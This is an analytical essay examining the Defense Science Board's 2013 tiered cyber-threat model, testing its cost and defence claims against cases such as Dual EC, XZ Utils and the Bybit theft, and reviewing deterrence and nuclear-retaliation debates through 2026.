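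The Dual EC generator is an example of influencing a product's design without owning its maker. Encryption depends on random numbers, and Dual EC was a method of producing them that the US standards agency had approved. It relied on a constant supplied by the NSA. Whoever chose that constant could have kept a secret that made the output predictable, and documents leaked in 2013 are strong evidence that the NSA did. Heilman (2013), on a personal website, says the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC a default. Reuters reported the same figure in December 2013, while RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. Influencing commercial products in this way is Tier V almost by definition.

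Someone else later exploited the same weakness. Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, used Dual EC in its firewalls with a different constant. In December 2015 it announced that unknown attackers had added code to the firewalls' operating system. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, found that the code created two vulnerabilities. One let an outsider log in as an administrator. The other replaced the constant, which let eavesdroppers decrypt private traffic. Bloomberg reported in 2021 that the intruders worked for China. The cost of the operation is unknown. The act fits Tier V, but the attackers' work was easier because the product already contained a generator that could hold a back door.

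In 2020 investigators discovered that intruders had added a back door to updates of Orion, a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service. Up to 18,000 customers installed an infected update, and the intruders then broke into a much smaller number of them, including nine federal agencies. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the cost. Planting code in updates is Tier V, and the number of victims suggests Tier VI. However, public accounts describe an operation carried out entirely through computers, without the spies or physical access that the task force associated with Tier VI.

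Israel's attack on Hezbollah in September 2024 is much easier to classify. The Lebanese armed group's pagers and hand-held radios exploded over two days, killing dozens of people, including children, and wounding more than 3,000. Israel had sold the pagers to Hezbollah through front companies, with explosives hidden in the batteries. Hezbollah paid for the devices, but the total cost of the operation isn't public.

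The planted item was a bomb, so "vulnerability" is a loose term for it. But the pagers are the closest real counterpart to the task force's imaginary chip, because they worked normally until a message triggered them. Inspection also failed. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had put the pagers through airport-style scanners and found nothing suspicious. The operation belongs in Tier VI because it combined espionage, manufacturing, front companies and military planning.

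In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI attributed to North Korea. The thieves had compromised the computer of a developer at Safe, whose software Bybit used to approve transfers, and altered the code that Safe's website delivered to its users. The altered code acted only on transactions from particular accounts, including Bybit's. Bybit's staff saw a routine transfer on their screens while they were actually approving a different one. According to Safe, the theft came only 17 days after the thieves compromised the developer's computer.

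This fits the description of Tier V because a state altered a commercial service to reach one of its customers. But changing a website's code is far easier than planting a chip in hardware, and these changes stayed in place for only about two days. North Korea was not among the three countries the task force named, although the words "such as" on page 2 allowed for others.

### Does it take billions of dollars and years?

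The XZ Utils back door is the strongest challenge to the task force's claim about cost. XZ Utils is a free data-compression program included in most versions of Linux, and for years a single volunteer did most of the work on it. In 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to contribute useful code. Other accounts, probably fake, pressed the volunteer to accept more help, and Jia Tan gradually gained the authority to publish new versions. One of those versions, released in February 2024, contained a back door that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands remotely on some Linux systems.

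Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the back door by chance after noticing that logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. He announced it on 29 March 2024, before the infected version had reached the stable releases of the major Linux systems. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The patience and secrecy of the operation suggest that a state was behind it, but no known step required a state's powers.

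The operation took years, as the task force would have expected, but it is hard to see how it could have cost billions. Five people working full time for two and a half years at $200,000 a year each would have cost $2.5 million. That is a guess, and probably a high one, since one or two people could have done the visible work.

One reply is that a single planted flaw does not give a state a dependable capability. The XZ Utils attempt failed, and a state that needs to get into a particular system on a particular date can't rely on going unnoticed in one volunteer project. It needs many operations under way, people to run them and some way of exploiting those that succeed. At $2.5 million each, a billion dollars would pay for 400 such attempts.

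Leaked American budgets show what a standing programme costs. *SIGINT Enabling* was an NSA project to make commercial products easier to spy on, partly by secretly influencing their designs. The budget page *SIGINT Enabling* (2013) lists $298.6 million for 2011, $275.4 million for 2012 and a request for $254.9 million for 2013, with 141 civilian posts. At that rate the project would have passed $1 billion in about four years. The definition of Tier V on page 22 also refers to an active program to "influence" commercial products, and the quotation marks are in the original. The task force, which had an adviser from the NSA, may have been thinking of such a programme, though the similar wording doesn't prove it.

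Breaking into computers and exploiting the access costs more. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *GENIE*, another leaked budget page, lists a request for $651.7 million for 2013 and 1,870 civilian and military posts for the NSA project that carried out such operations. The two projects together would have cost about $900 million that year, so "billions" is a reasonable estimate for a large state programme over several years.

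But this justifies the price of Tier VI better than the price of Tier V, because scale is one of the main differences between the two. If most of the money pays for scale, an attacker could enter Tier V for much less. The Defense Science Board task force also cannot have meant only that high-tier attackers are rich enough to spend billions if they choose, because it explained on page 22 that the dollar figures in its diagram of the tiers show the "nominal investment required to participate" at each tier.

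The cost seems to depend mostly on the product. Jia Tan needed only patience and programming skill to gain control of XZ Utils, because its sole regular maintainer was a volunteer who needed help. To put an altered chip into a particular missile, an attacker would have to get past a contractor's security, make a convincing copy and keep the secret through years of inspections. The task force's estimate may well be right for the missile, but the definition of Tier V covers both cases.

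## What defences did the report think would work against Tiers I to IV?

The Defense Science Board task force held that properly executed defences stop Tiers I and II, yet red teams using Tier I and II methods invariably broke in. It explained this by arguing that the Pentagon executed its defences badly. Its programme for the low tiers therefore mostly aimed to make a very large organisation do routine things reliably. Against Tiers III and IV, the task force also hoped to find intruders sooner and limit the damage.

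On pages 67 to 70 the task force blamed military culture for poor security, saying that commanders put the mission first and treated security as an afterthought. In one case, the same person let a red team in through the same known flaw two years running. The department could dismiss people who kept failing fitness tests, but its system for rating units' readiness to fight had no criteria for the computers those units depended on. The task force wanted people who failed security training to lose network access until they retrained, and to face dismissal if they failed repeatedly.

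This explanation is plausible, but it can easily become circular. If we treat every break-in as proof of bad execution, no break-in can count against the claim that good execution works. A fair test would measure how well people maintain their networks before an attack, then check whether the well-maintained ones resist it. The Pentagon's test office was collecting roughly this kind of evidence.

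### What the red teams found

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the testing of American weapons and also assesses network security during military exercises. Its *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)* for fiscal year 2011 covers 23 assessments, most of them against low- and mid-level threats. With enough time, red teams "routinely" got in. The task force cited this annual report on page 28, so the task force's word "invariably" and its restriction to Tiers I and II slightly overstate the finding. But DOT&E also found that patching and the use of anti-virus software had got worse, which supports the task force's diagnosis.

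The best evidence for the rule is in DOT&E's *Information Assurance and Interoperability*, which covers 2012. Red teams still got in, with few exceptions, but in at least one assessment strict enforcement of basic requirements measurably reduced their success without eliminating it. This is encouraging, but it is a single case reported without figures.

The results for 2013 are less favourable. DOT&E's *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability (IOP)* for that year reported that compliance with security standards improved in almost every key area, yet red teams consistently got in. DOT&E concluded that compliance was "necessary but not sufficient". Scans kept finding missing patches at about the same rate as before, so this doesn't refute the task force. But red teams also relied heavily on stolen and default passwords. An attacker with a stolen password needs no software flaw, so even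 perfect patching would not keep out every low-tier attacker.

These exercises were an imperfect test. In 2013 most of them included only local defenders, without the central teams that did much of the work of protecting the networks, which probably made the defences look worse than they were. On the other hand, commanders seldom let red teams disrupt operations. The Defense Science Board task force, however, wrote on page 5 that the disruption was typically so great that an exercise had to start again without the cyber attack. DOT&E reported no serious disruption in the 2011 exercises it assessed, and none in 2012. The task force may have been thinking of other exercises, but the annual report it cited doesn't support its description.

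Later results are mixed. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report* describes persistent flaws in software patching in 2017. A year later, according to Edwards (2019) in *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture*, red teams were finding it harder to get in, but DOT&E estimated that the improvement was not outpacing potential adversaries' growing capabilities. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessments* for 2019 draws on nearly 40 assessments of commands and services and warns of a widening gap between the Pentagon's red teams and hostile states. Keeping out a red team is therefore weak evidence that a network could keep out a state. For 2025, DOT&E had too little data to evaluate whether US Cyber Command's system for conducting cyber operations would keep working under attack.

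### The programme in Chapter 8

By 2013 the Pentagon had spent more than 15 years and a great deal of money on network defence. The Defense Science Board task force judged the defences between its unclassified network and the internet "only marginally effective" (p. 55). It proposed a common set of minimum standards, which it compared to a building code. Military services could design their networks differently as long as every network met the standards.

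The first requirement was segmentation, which means dividing a network into parts so that staff can disconnect an infected part before the infection spreads. The task force wanted trials to find out what else stops working when a part is disconnected.

The report also recommended continuous monitoring inside networks as well as at their edges, and even inside weapons. A sensor might detect a processor doing calculations unrelated to its job. An attacker would then have to deceive both the weapon and the sensor without setting off an alarm. Encryption could not replace such monitoring, because a computer has to decrypt data before using it, and advanced attackers were reading the data once it was decrypted.

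Overworked technicians did most patching by hand, on networks with about 6 million devices. The task force wanted to automate this work, but some machines ran software so old that its makers no longer issued patches. If the department couldn't afford to update these machines, the task force wanted it to put them behind firewalls and assume that attackers had already compromised them. Auditors would check each part of the network every 12 to 18 months, and the results would count towards the commander's readiness rating. The task force also complained that the department exempted new systems from its rules too readily.

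The last requirement was recovery. Skilled intruders can be back within minutes or hours, and they often watch defenders trying to remove them, so defenders need a separate way to communicate. Defenders also need a clean copy of the software to restore, although a patient attacker may have hidden something in the copy.

The task force expected these measures to cost less than $50 million a year and take 6 to 18 months, partly because automation would free staff for other work. It was too optimistic about the timing. A later task force found in the Defense Science Board's *Cyber Defense Management* (2016) that the department was still collecting most of its compliance figures by hand and that most of its systems still lacked adequate protection.

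### Two models

The State Department had already tried something similar on a network of 100,000 desktop computers. It scanned them every 36 to 72 hours, fixed the worst problems daily, graded each part of the network and held managers responsible for the results. It also circulated the grades internally to press managers with poor grades to improve.

The Defense Science Board task force described how to organise the work but gave no figures for break-ins before and after the scheme, so its account doesn't show how many attackers the scheme kept out. The Board's 2016 group went further, citing work by the State Department and an Australian intelligence agency as "ample evidence" that good basic upkeep deflects the vast majority of attacks. But it specified that it meant the number of attacks. A network that deflects 99 percent of 10,000 attacks still lets in 100, and those may be the ones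 that matter.

The other model came from defence contractors. After advanced attacks on several of them in 2005, Gordon England, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, called in the chief executives of the Pentagon's biggest suppliers and set up a programme for sharing information about attacks. The companies appointed security chiefs, divided their networks and audited each part, using simulated break-ins among other methods. A division that failed an audit had to explain to the chief executive and the board how it planned to improve.

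The contractors' employees on the Defense Science Board task force probably knew these practices well, but they were also praising their own industry. On page 57 the task force acknowledged that the companies couldn't block all middle- and high-tier attacks and "still are not perfect against lower-tier attacks". Even the task force's best example therefore fell short of the rule that good defences stop Tiers I and II. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that good upkeep makes low-tier attacks rarer and more expensive.

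### Which products address which tiers?

The task force's table of commercial security technologies (pp. 63-64) gives these ratings:

| Technology | Tiers |
|---|---|
| Automatic checking and patching of servers and network equipment | I and II |
| Central management of mobile devices' settings | I and II |
| Browsers that confine hostile code | I and II |
| Sealed compartments for an organisation's data on mobile devices | I to III |
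| Monitoring and protection of cloud servers | I to IV |
| Control over who may receive and read documents | I to IV |
| Analysis of very large collections of activity logs | I to IV |
| Tracking of devices' settings, with real-time restoration | I to IV |
| Real-time analysis and blocking of network traffic | I to IV |

Patching fixes known flaws, so it makes sense for its rating to stop at Tier II. Most of the technologies rated for the widest range of tiers help defenders notice an intruder, restrict what the intruder can do or undo the damage. These measures can help even if nobody knew about the flaw. The rating for browsers is harder to understand, because a browser that confines hostile code may do so even when the code exploits a new flaw, and the task force gave a higher rating to similar technology for mobile devices.

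The Defense Science Board task force described a benefit for each technology but cited no tests. It also didn't define "addressed", which can't mean "stopped", because document control's rating extends to Tier IV even though its only listed benefit is that it "mitigates some information disclosures". Several security companies briefed the task force and may have supplied evidence that it didn't publish, but the published ratings are expert opinion about what a product can contribute.

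These defences also depend on the product being set up correctly. The Pentagon was already installing a security program called the Host Based Security System on its computers. In both 2011 and 2012, DOT&E found that most of the installations it observed had incorrect or ineffective settings.

### Why limit the damage?

Some Tier III and IV attackers will get in through unknown flaws, but they usually have more to do once inside. A spy who wants the plans for an aircraft still has to find the computer that holds them, copy them and send them out. Any of these steps can raise an alarm, even if the flaw was new. Segmentation puts barriers in the spy's way, and monitoring gives the defenders a chance to react.

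On page 58 the Defense Science Board task force explained that stopping low-tier attacks would also make more serious intrusions easier to deal with, because it would reduce the "noise level" on the networks. Technicians who no longer spent their days patching by hand could hunt for intruders instead. When a new flaw becomes public, a quick patch protects the system from the low-tier attackers who will try to exploit it.

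Detection was the weak point, since defenders can't contain an intruder they haven't noticed. DOT&E reported low detection rates in both 2011 and 2012. In the 2012 exercises, people sometimes didn't report attacks because they mistook them for maintenance problems or an artificial feature of the exercise.

The evidence on carrying on with damaged systems was more encouraging. When computers failed to exchange data for ordinary technical reasons, operators usually found another way to complete the mission. In one 2013 case described by DOT&E, they switched to voice communications, which took three to five times as long. But improvised solutions can create new risks, which is a reason to plan and practise the alternatives in advance. Some operators moved data between systems on portable drives, as the person who probably caused the 2008 infection had done.

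### A requirement nobody can test

The task force warned against requiring protection from Tiers III and IV (pp. 77-78). This warning is probably the most important passage in the report for anyone who wants to use the tiers as a security standard.

Testers can check a system against a list of known flaws, but no such list exists for undiscovered ones. They could therefore prove that a system failed the requirement but never that it met it, so the contractor would never know when it had done enough.

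So a system can't have a tier rating in the way that a fire door can have a 60-minute rating, and nobody could check a claim that a product was "Tier IV secure". A laboratory can expose every door to the same standard fire, but no two Tier III attackers are alike, and the tier's definition doesn't specify how many people will attack a particular system or for how long.

The task force preferred to test what a system does when something goes wrong. Its examples, on page 84, were an alternative communications path, a degraded mode of operation and overflowing buffers (small areas of temporary memory) in a processor. Testers can cut a missile battery's main link and see whether orders still arrive by the backup. The result is useful whatever flaw an attacker might use to cut the link, provided the attacker has not also sabotaged the backup.

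Pentagon testers now take a similar approach. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for "testable, operationally relevant requirements". DTE&A, the office for testing during development, lists reporting, mitigating and recovering from a cyber event on its cyber testing page. Neither is evidence that the 2013 report influenced current practice.

The task force wasn't entirely consistent. On page 78 it wrote that not every capability must protect against Tiers III and IV, "but all must defend against a Tier I-II threat". The first half implies that some capabilities must protect against Tiers III and IV, which the task force had just called infeasible. It probably meant that these capabilities should limit the effects of such attacks, as it said earlier on the same page.

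Resistance to Tiers I and II, the minimum for every system, is much easier to test, but a system that passes could fail within days as new vulnerabilities become public. Symantec reported about 14 a day in 2011. A workable minimum would therefore have to cover maintenance, including how quickly staff install patches. The task force proposed isolating or replacing old systems that could not meet the standard.

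The tiers can still describe a test. On page 53, the task force proposed tracking the average sophistication of the attackers in the Pentagon's war games and red-team exercises. If a team able to find new flaws attacked a system for six weeks without stopping its mission, a commander who heard about it would know how hard the team had tried, which a certificate of protection against Tier III would leave out.

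## What did the report say about defending against Tiers V and VI?

The Defense Science Board task force wrote that, with the technology of the time, it was "not possible to defend with confidence against the most sophisticated cyber attacks" (p. 1). It also wrote that protecting all of the military's systems from such attacks was "neither feasible nor affordable" (pp. 15, 32). The first statement is about how good a defence can be, while the second is also about how many systems the Pentagon can afford to defend.

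The task force seems to have believed that no defence can guarantee safety from Tiers V and VI, and that a defence good enough to rely on costs too much to give to every system. On page 40 it went further and wrote that the high-tier threat "could not be defended against". That overstates its own position, because its most expensive recommendations were to protect the nuclear forces and a small part of the conventional forces from high-tier attacks, which would be pointless if no defence worked.

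### The contaminated backup

Testers are unlikely to find a well-hidden planted flaw, and the task force saw no technical approach that would fully protect the department from a determined adversary (p. 30). Its best example concerns backups (p. 62).

Technicians who look after an important system may keep a "gold copy" of its software, a trusted master version. If an attack disables the system, they can wipe it and reinstall the gold copy. But the gold copy has to change as the software changes, so a patient attacker can hide malicious code in the system and wait for an update to carry it into the gold copy. Restoring the system after an attack then reinstalls the malicious code. Going back to an older copy helps only if the technicians know when the code arrived, and it also undoes every patch since then. If the attacker has altered a chip, even clean software may not be enough.

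Tools already existed to check that a new gold copy contained only the intended changes, and the department used them on some important systems, such as those that control the firing of strategic weapons. But the tools needed so much human work that the task force thought they would be hard to use widely.

The task force gave little other support for the economic premise. It warned on page 43 that making all conventional forces resilient to high-tier attacks would overwhelm the department's technical, managerial and financial resources, but it never estimated the cost. The premise is still plausible for an organisation as large as the Pentagon.

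Power, water and air traffic control systems are easier to protect than some others. The task force noted on page 76 that they are relatively few, can run on modest amounts of data and can tolerate decisions that take seconds. It suggested trusted hardware, monitoring for tampering, and a rule that two people must agree before anyone overrides a critical control. The two-person rule would not work for a weapon that has to react in microseconds.

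### Intelligence on the attackers

On page 9, the Defense Science Board task force wrote that the Defense Department could not mitigate the high-tier threat without better intelligence. Nobody can test every part of every system for planted flaws, but inspectors know where to look if they get a tip about which supplier or component an attacker has chosen. The Americans found the GUNMAN typewriters this way, after a warning from an ally.

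The task force wanted the intelligence agencies to identify the foreign organisations that develop cyber weapons, along with their leaders, tools, partners and intentions (p. 47). It also wanted information that would help the United States act against those organisations, and a separate effort to collect intelligence on the supply chain. The Board left the appendix detailing a proposed counterintelligence capability out of the public version.

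Intelligence is useful only if it reaches the people who maintain the systems. The task force complained on page 48 that the department often classified information about successful attacks, so people defending similar systems did not know what to expect. It proposed counting intelligence reports and how many of them led to changes in a system. The second count is the better measure, but it doesn't include what the agencies missed.

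### The segmented force

The task force wanted the Pentagon to set aside a small group of conventional weapons, keep them apart from everything else and bring only those up to the highest standard of resilience. It gave the notional example of 20 aircraft, chosen by tail number from a fleet of hundreds (p. 43). These aircraft could not be shared between missions, as B-52 bombers are between nuclear and conventional ones.

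The candidates for the force, listed on page 44, were long-range bombers with cruise missiles, submarines with cruise missiles, and conventional ballistic missiles, which were not yet operational. Four submarines at sea could together carry more than 600 missiles. The force would have its own command links, using protected satellite channels, very low frequency radio and dedicated fibre-optic cable. It would also keep simplified operating systems in reserve for wartime, presumably so that an enemy could not study them beforehand.

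The task force expected the segmented force to be slightly less capable than ordinary forces in a war without cyberattacks, because its isolation would deny it the benefits of shared networks. It expected the force to be far more capable against an enemy who attacked those networks. The task force also warned against letting the force grow into a "resource black hole" (p. 77).

Singer and Friedman's *What about deterrence in an era of cyberwar* describes the proposal as a new military force specially designed to retaliate for a cyber strike. Retaliation was certainly the purpose, but "new" is a little misleading because the task force wanted to use existing weapons as far as possible.

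The model was the nuclear force, which already relied on segregation, inspection and trusted suppliers (p. 72). But an aircraft taken from an existing fleet keeps its old parts, and if one of them is a chip with a hidden trigger, cutting the aircraft's outside links does not make it safe. The task force partly recognised this problem, and wanted the department to control the force's components throughout their lives until somebody developed a way to return a system to a known, trusted state. Such control is much easier with a new aircraft than with one that has been flying for decades.

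A small force is also easier to target, because an enemy could concentrate its spies, hackers and missiles on 20 aircraft at a few bases. As a partial answer, the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on Cyber Deterrence* (2017), which James Gosler also co-chaired, proposed that the Pentagon keep improving its ordinary forces as well, so that adversaries could not devote all their effort to the protected ones (p. 27).

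### Nuclear and cyber forces

The Defense Science Board task force's first recommendation was to ensure that the nuclear forces would survive a high-tier cyberattack. The Pentagon regularly checked the reliability of its nuclear weapons, but it had not assessed most of the systems from end to end against such an attack (p. 7). A 2007 Air Force study had covered part of the land-based missile force. "Survivable" had traditionally meant able to retaliate after withstanding a massive nuclear strike, including the electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. The task force wanted the word to cover sabotage through suppliers, insiders and communications links too.

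The report argued on page 42 that this was necessary whether or not anyone believed the United States would answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons. That seems right, because a government that fears losing its missiles to hackers may be tempted to fire them early.

The task force also wanted the United States to be able to respond with cyber operations of its own, potentially hundreds at once, while defending against a similar number (p. 51). It found almost no modelling of a war on that scale apart from a recent NSA war game, and compared the situation to the end of the Second World War, when the United States had an atomic bomb but had not worked out a strategy for it. It asked for war games, more trained staff, a formal career path and clear rules about who could authorise an attack, but did not say how many people the force would need.

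The task force explained why cyber weapons make an awkward deterrent. The attacker needs hidden access to the target, which can take months or years to obtain. The target may change its equipment at any time, and it can usually remove the attacker's code if it finds it. Offensive cyber "will always be a fragile capability", the task force wrote on page 49. A threat also has to be visible to deter anyone, but demonstrating a cyber weapon can reveal how to counter it. Bombers and submarines don't have this drawback, which helps explain why the task force wanted them as well.

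### Making attacks more expensive

The measures against the low and middle tiers would not stop a high-tier attacker, but they would make it harder for one to move through a network unnoticed. The task force hoped this would raise the attacker's costs. On page 74 it described success against Tiers V and VI as frustrating the attackers and causing them extra expense, a much more modest goal than keeping them out.

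Suppose, to use invented figures, that a foreign agency spends $1 billion a year on operations that cost $10 million each. It can afford 100. If better defences raise the cost to $25 million, it can afford 40, and if monitoring exposes half of those before they achieve anything, 20 succeed.

But the agency chooses which operations to give up, and will presumably keep the most valuable. If it needs only 15 successes to cripple its opponent in a war, the defences do not prevent this. The calculation also assumes that each operation must justify its full cost, but a flaw planted in a popular product can serve many operations. Raising an attacker's costs is therefore most useful against spying on many targets and least useful against a single decisive attack.

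### What the measures would cost

The Defense Science Board task force did not prepare detailed estimates, but it gave rough cost bands and timescales on page 82.

| Recommendation | Cost per year | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the nuclear forces; choose and protect a segmented force | More than $500 million | 36 to 60 months |
| Improve intelligence on high-tier attackers | Less than $50 million | 12 to 24 months |
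| Build offensive cyber forces | $50 million to $100 million | 12 to 24 months |
| Improve defences against Tiers I to IV | Less than $50 million | 6 to 18 months |
| Change the department's security culture | Less than $50 million | 12 to 48 months |
| Build resilience requirements into the forces | $50 million to $100 million | 12 to 24 months |

The five cheaper rows add up to at most $350 million a year, so most of the money would go to protecting the forces meant to retaliate. The first row has no upper limit, so a total can't be calculated. The intelligence estimate looks low beside the NSA's annual budget for SIGINT Enabling, which was more than five times as large, but the task force was presumably estimating the cost of adding to existing work.

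### Can the high tiers be deterred?

The Defense Science Board task force expected deterrence to work against a catastrophic cyberattack because the few states able to launch one had much to lose, the United States could identify the attacker, and some of the forces it needed to retaliate would survive.

This argument is reasonable for catastrophic attacks but much weaker for spying and gradual theft. The task force partly acknowledged this on page 4, where it wrote that the adversaries who had been infiltrating American systems for years were "almost never deterred".

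According to the Defense Science Board's 2017 deterrence group, China stole intellectual property from American companies on a massive scale for at least ten years. It had cities and an economy to lose throughout, but nobody expects to lose a city over stolen blueprints. States outside the task force's short list of examples were also willing to do damage. Iran disrupted Wall Street firms in 2012 and 2013, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, and North Korea hacked Sony Pictures in 2014.

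Attribution is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. The 2013 task force conceded on page 40 that identifying the source of an isolated attack could be slow and difficult. But it expected a massive attack to leave clues, because the attacker would have to plan it and use several routes. It also expected a long campaign to give intelligence agencies time to investigate. By that reasoning, the United States should also be able to attribute years of theft, and it did publicly blame China. However, the Defense Science Board's deterrence group warned on page 25 that skilled attackers might plant evidence against someone else, and that the government might have to reveal secret sources to make a convincing public case.

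Surviving bombers and submarines are little help against theft, because using them would be far out of proportion. The deterrence group wrote on page 6 that "massive retaliation" for limited cyberattacks by Russia or China was not credible. It wanted a range of smaller responses, including sanctions, prosecutions and cyber operations. It said the United States should always punish the theft of commercial secrets and hacking to influence elections, but not ordinary spying, since the United States considers cyber espionage legitimate and "undertakes it extensively". The group was less sure about the 2015 theft of some 18 million personal records from the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. It said some people would consider that theft egregious enough for a strong response.

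Planted flaws are hard to classify as spying or attack, because someone who finds hostile code in an electricity grid may be unable to tell whether it is there to collect information or to cause a blackout. The group mentioned two such programs found in the American grid, HAVEX and BlackEnergy (p. 7). A threat of retaliation might deter a state from triggering its code but not from planting more, so the code would already be in place if deterrence failed in a crisis.

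Deterrence is also least reliable during a major war, when the Pentagon most needs its weapons to work. The deterrence group did not expect deterrence to prevent even debilitating cyberattacks on American forces in such a war if the attacks did little harm to civilians (p. 4). This strengthens the case for a segmented force, which would be worth having even if it deterred nobody.

The group described the existing American effort to deter cyberattacks as "largely reactive and not effective" (p. 11). James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate in January 2017 that he could not place much confidence in cyber deterrence, because cyber capabilities are hard to see and evaluate. The group took this as a reason to have other kinds of response available.

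### Nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack

The Defense Science Board task force called a cyberattack "existential" if it could do enough damage that the government might lose control of the country (p. 2). It thought such an attack would in the end have the same impact as a nuclear attack, and wanted nuclear weapons to remain "the ultimate response" (p. 8). The Obama administration's 2010 review of nuclear policy reserved nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances" and essentially did not address cyberattacks. The task force presumed that a catastrophic high-tier attack would qualify (p. 41).

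The report gave too little support for its comparison with nuclear war. The task force wrote on page 5 that the damage could be equivalent to a power cut of a few days if the effects were reversible, or could take months to years to repair if the attack destroyed machinery. The worst case, a country without electricity for a year, would cause terrible suffering, but no cyberattack has come close to it.

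Richard Clarke, who had advised George W. Bush on cybersecurity, and Steve Andreasen, a former arms control official on the National Security Council staff, objected to threatening nuclear retaliation for cyberattacks in a June 2013 *Washington Post* article. They feared the policy would commit the United States to using nuclear weapons very early and to keeping them ready for prompt launch. They thought Russia and China would probably copy it and other countries would follow, planners would draw up longer target lists, and efforts to reduce nuclear arsenals would stall. They also thought that threatening nuclear war over "lesser contingencies" would make the threat less believable when it mattered most. They preferred better defences, action against the attackers, and diplomacy.

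Elbridge Colby, then an analyst at the research organisation CNA, replied in *Cyberwar and the Nuclear Option*, published in The National Interest. He pointed out that the task force was discussing attacks on the scale of a nuclear strike, in which planes fell out of the sky and food rotted, not the disruption of a bank. Such an attack might also cripple the conventional forces that Clarke and Andreasen would presumably rely on for retaliation. If Russia or China knew that the United States would never respond with nuclear weapons, either could exploit that in a confrontation over the Baltic states or the South China Sea. Colby added that the policy would not oblige a president to use nuclear weapons, and that protecting them from hackers would give the president more time to decide.

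Colby is more convincing about speed. The task force wanted conventional and cyber options so that a president could try them before using nuclear weapons, and an attack that paralysed a country would leave little doubt that it was serious. But his argument about crippled conventional forces is strongest if the Pentagon never builds the segmented force. If 20 bombers and a few submarines full of cruise missiles can still retaliate, there is less need for a nuclear threat.

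The underlying disagreement is about what keeps nuclear weapons from being used. Clarke and Andreasen wanted to shrink the list of events that could lead to nuclear war. Colby thought adversaries would behave more cautiously if the list stayed long enough to frighten them. The Arms Control Association's *Is There A Place For Nuclear Deterrence in Cyberspace?* supports Clarke and Andreasen's position, calling nuclear retaliation for a major cyberattack neither proportional nor credible. No experiment can settle the disagreement, and the lack of any existential cyberattack so far is consistent with both views.

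American policy has moved towards Colby's position. The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response in extreme circumstances, which could include significant non-nuclear attacks on civilians, infrastructure, nuclear forces, or the command and warning systems of those forces. This wording was broad enough to cover cyberattacks, though it did not single them out. The Biden administration's 2022 review also kept a nuclear response available for a narrow range of very serious non-nuclear attacks.

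Colby now oversees this policy as under secretary of defense. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026), he told the Senate on 3 March 2026 that he did not plan a formal review because he thought the "declaratory policy" of the first Trump term was very good. Declaratory policy is what a government says publicly about when it might use nuclear weapons. His remark endorses the 2018 position in general, though he was not speaking specifically about cyberattacks.

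The 2026 National Defense Strategy is vaguer. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) complained that it contains only a few sentences on nuclear posture, including a promise to maintain a deterrent that can address "the strategic threats to our country". CSIS's *Trump’s New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization and Arms Control* described a new emphasis on "escalation management", or keeping a conflict from growing out of control.

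The Pentagon has since begun a less formal "nuclear strategy review" under Colby, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026) reported that officials previewed the review's results on 5 August and that it would recommend more limited nuclear options. These would fit Colby's 2013 argument that a president need not use many weapons, but the officials presented them as options for nuclear warfighting, not as a response to cyberattacks.

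### What the Pentagon did

The segmented force apparently did not exist four years later. In February 2017 the Defense Science Board's deterrence group recommended much the same force under the name "Thin Line", and gave officials three months to propose what it should include. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced such a force since, although it might prefer to keep the details secret.

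The 2017 version added attack submarines to the candidates and put more emphasis on electricity. Bases depend on civilian infrastructure, so an enemy could ground even a perfectly protected bomber by cutting off its power and fuel. The group wanted the military services to plan how to restore power and communications, and utilities to have a way to recover the cost of protecting the power supply.

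The report also proposed a permanent red team at the NSA that would imitate Russia and China and attack the most important weapons by every available route, including suppliers and insiders. It modelled the team on the programme that looks for weaknesses in ballistic missile submarines. It also recommended that the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, give an annual assessment of how confident he was that they would work under a high-tier cyberattack.

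Congress acted on both subjects in December 2017. The defence act for the 2018 fiscal year required the Pentagon to plan a Strategic Cybersecurity Program covering nuclear, long-range strike and offensive cyber systems. It also required the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess every year whether the nuclear command system could keep operating through a cyberattack by Russia or China. This is the clearest case of a 2013 recommendation becoming a lasting duty, although the 2017 proposal was closer to the act in time and wording.

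Progress on ordinary weapons was slower. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported in *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) that Pentagon testers had routinely found serious vulnerabilities in weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. The testers used fairly simple tools, so the weapons were failing against attacks well below Tier V. In 2021, eight years after the task force had asked for cybersecurity requirements in contracts, the GAO looked at five weapon programmes and found that three of the contracts had contained none when the Pentagon awarded them.

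There is much less public evidence about nuclear command, because the government does not publish the annual assessments. In July 2025 intruders used a previously unknown vulnerability in Microsoft's SharePoint software to get into systems at the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the warheads. The Energy Department said the attack affected only a very small number of systems. This was a middle-tier method, and the incident provides little evidence about whether the command system would survive a high-tier attack.

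The Pentagon is also modernising its nuclear missiles, submarines, bombers and command system all at once, a strain that a witness called "immense" in a statement published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026). Replacing old equipment gives it a chance to control the parts from the beginning, which it could never do with an existing fleet. But the new equipment also contains more modern electronics. The deterrence group warned on page 18 against connecting new nuclear systems to networks by default, because every connection gives an attacker another way in.

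## Which later frameworks cite the hierarchy, and what do they take from it?

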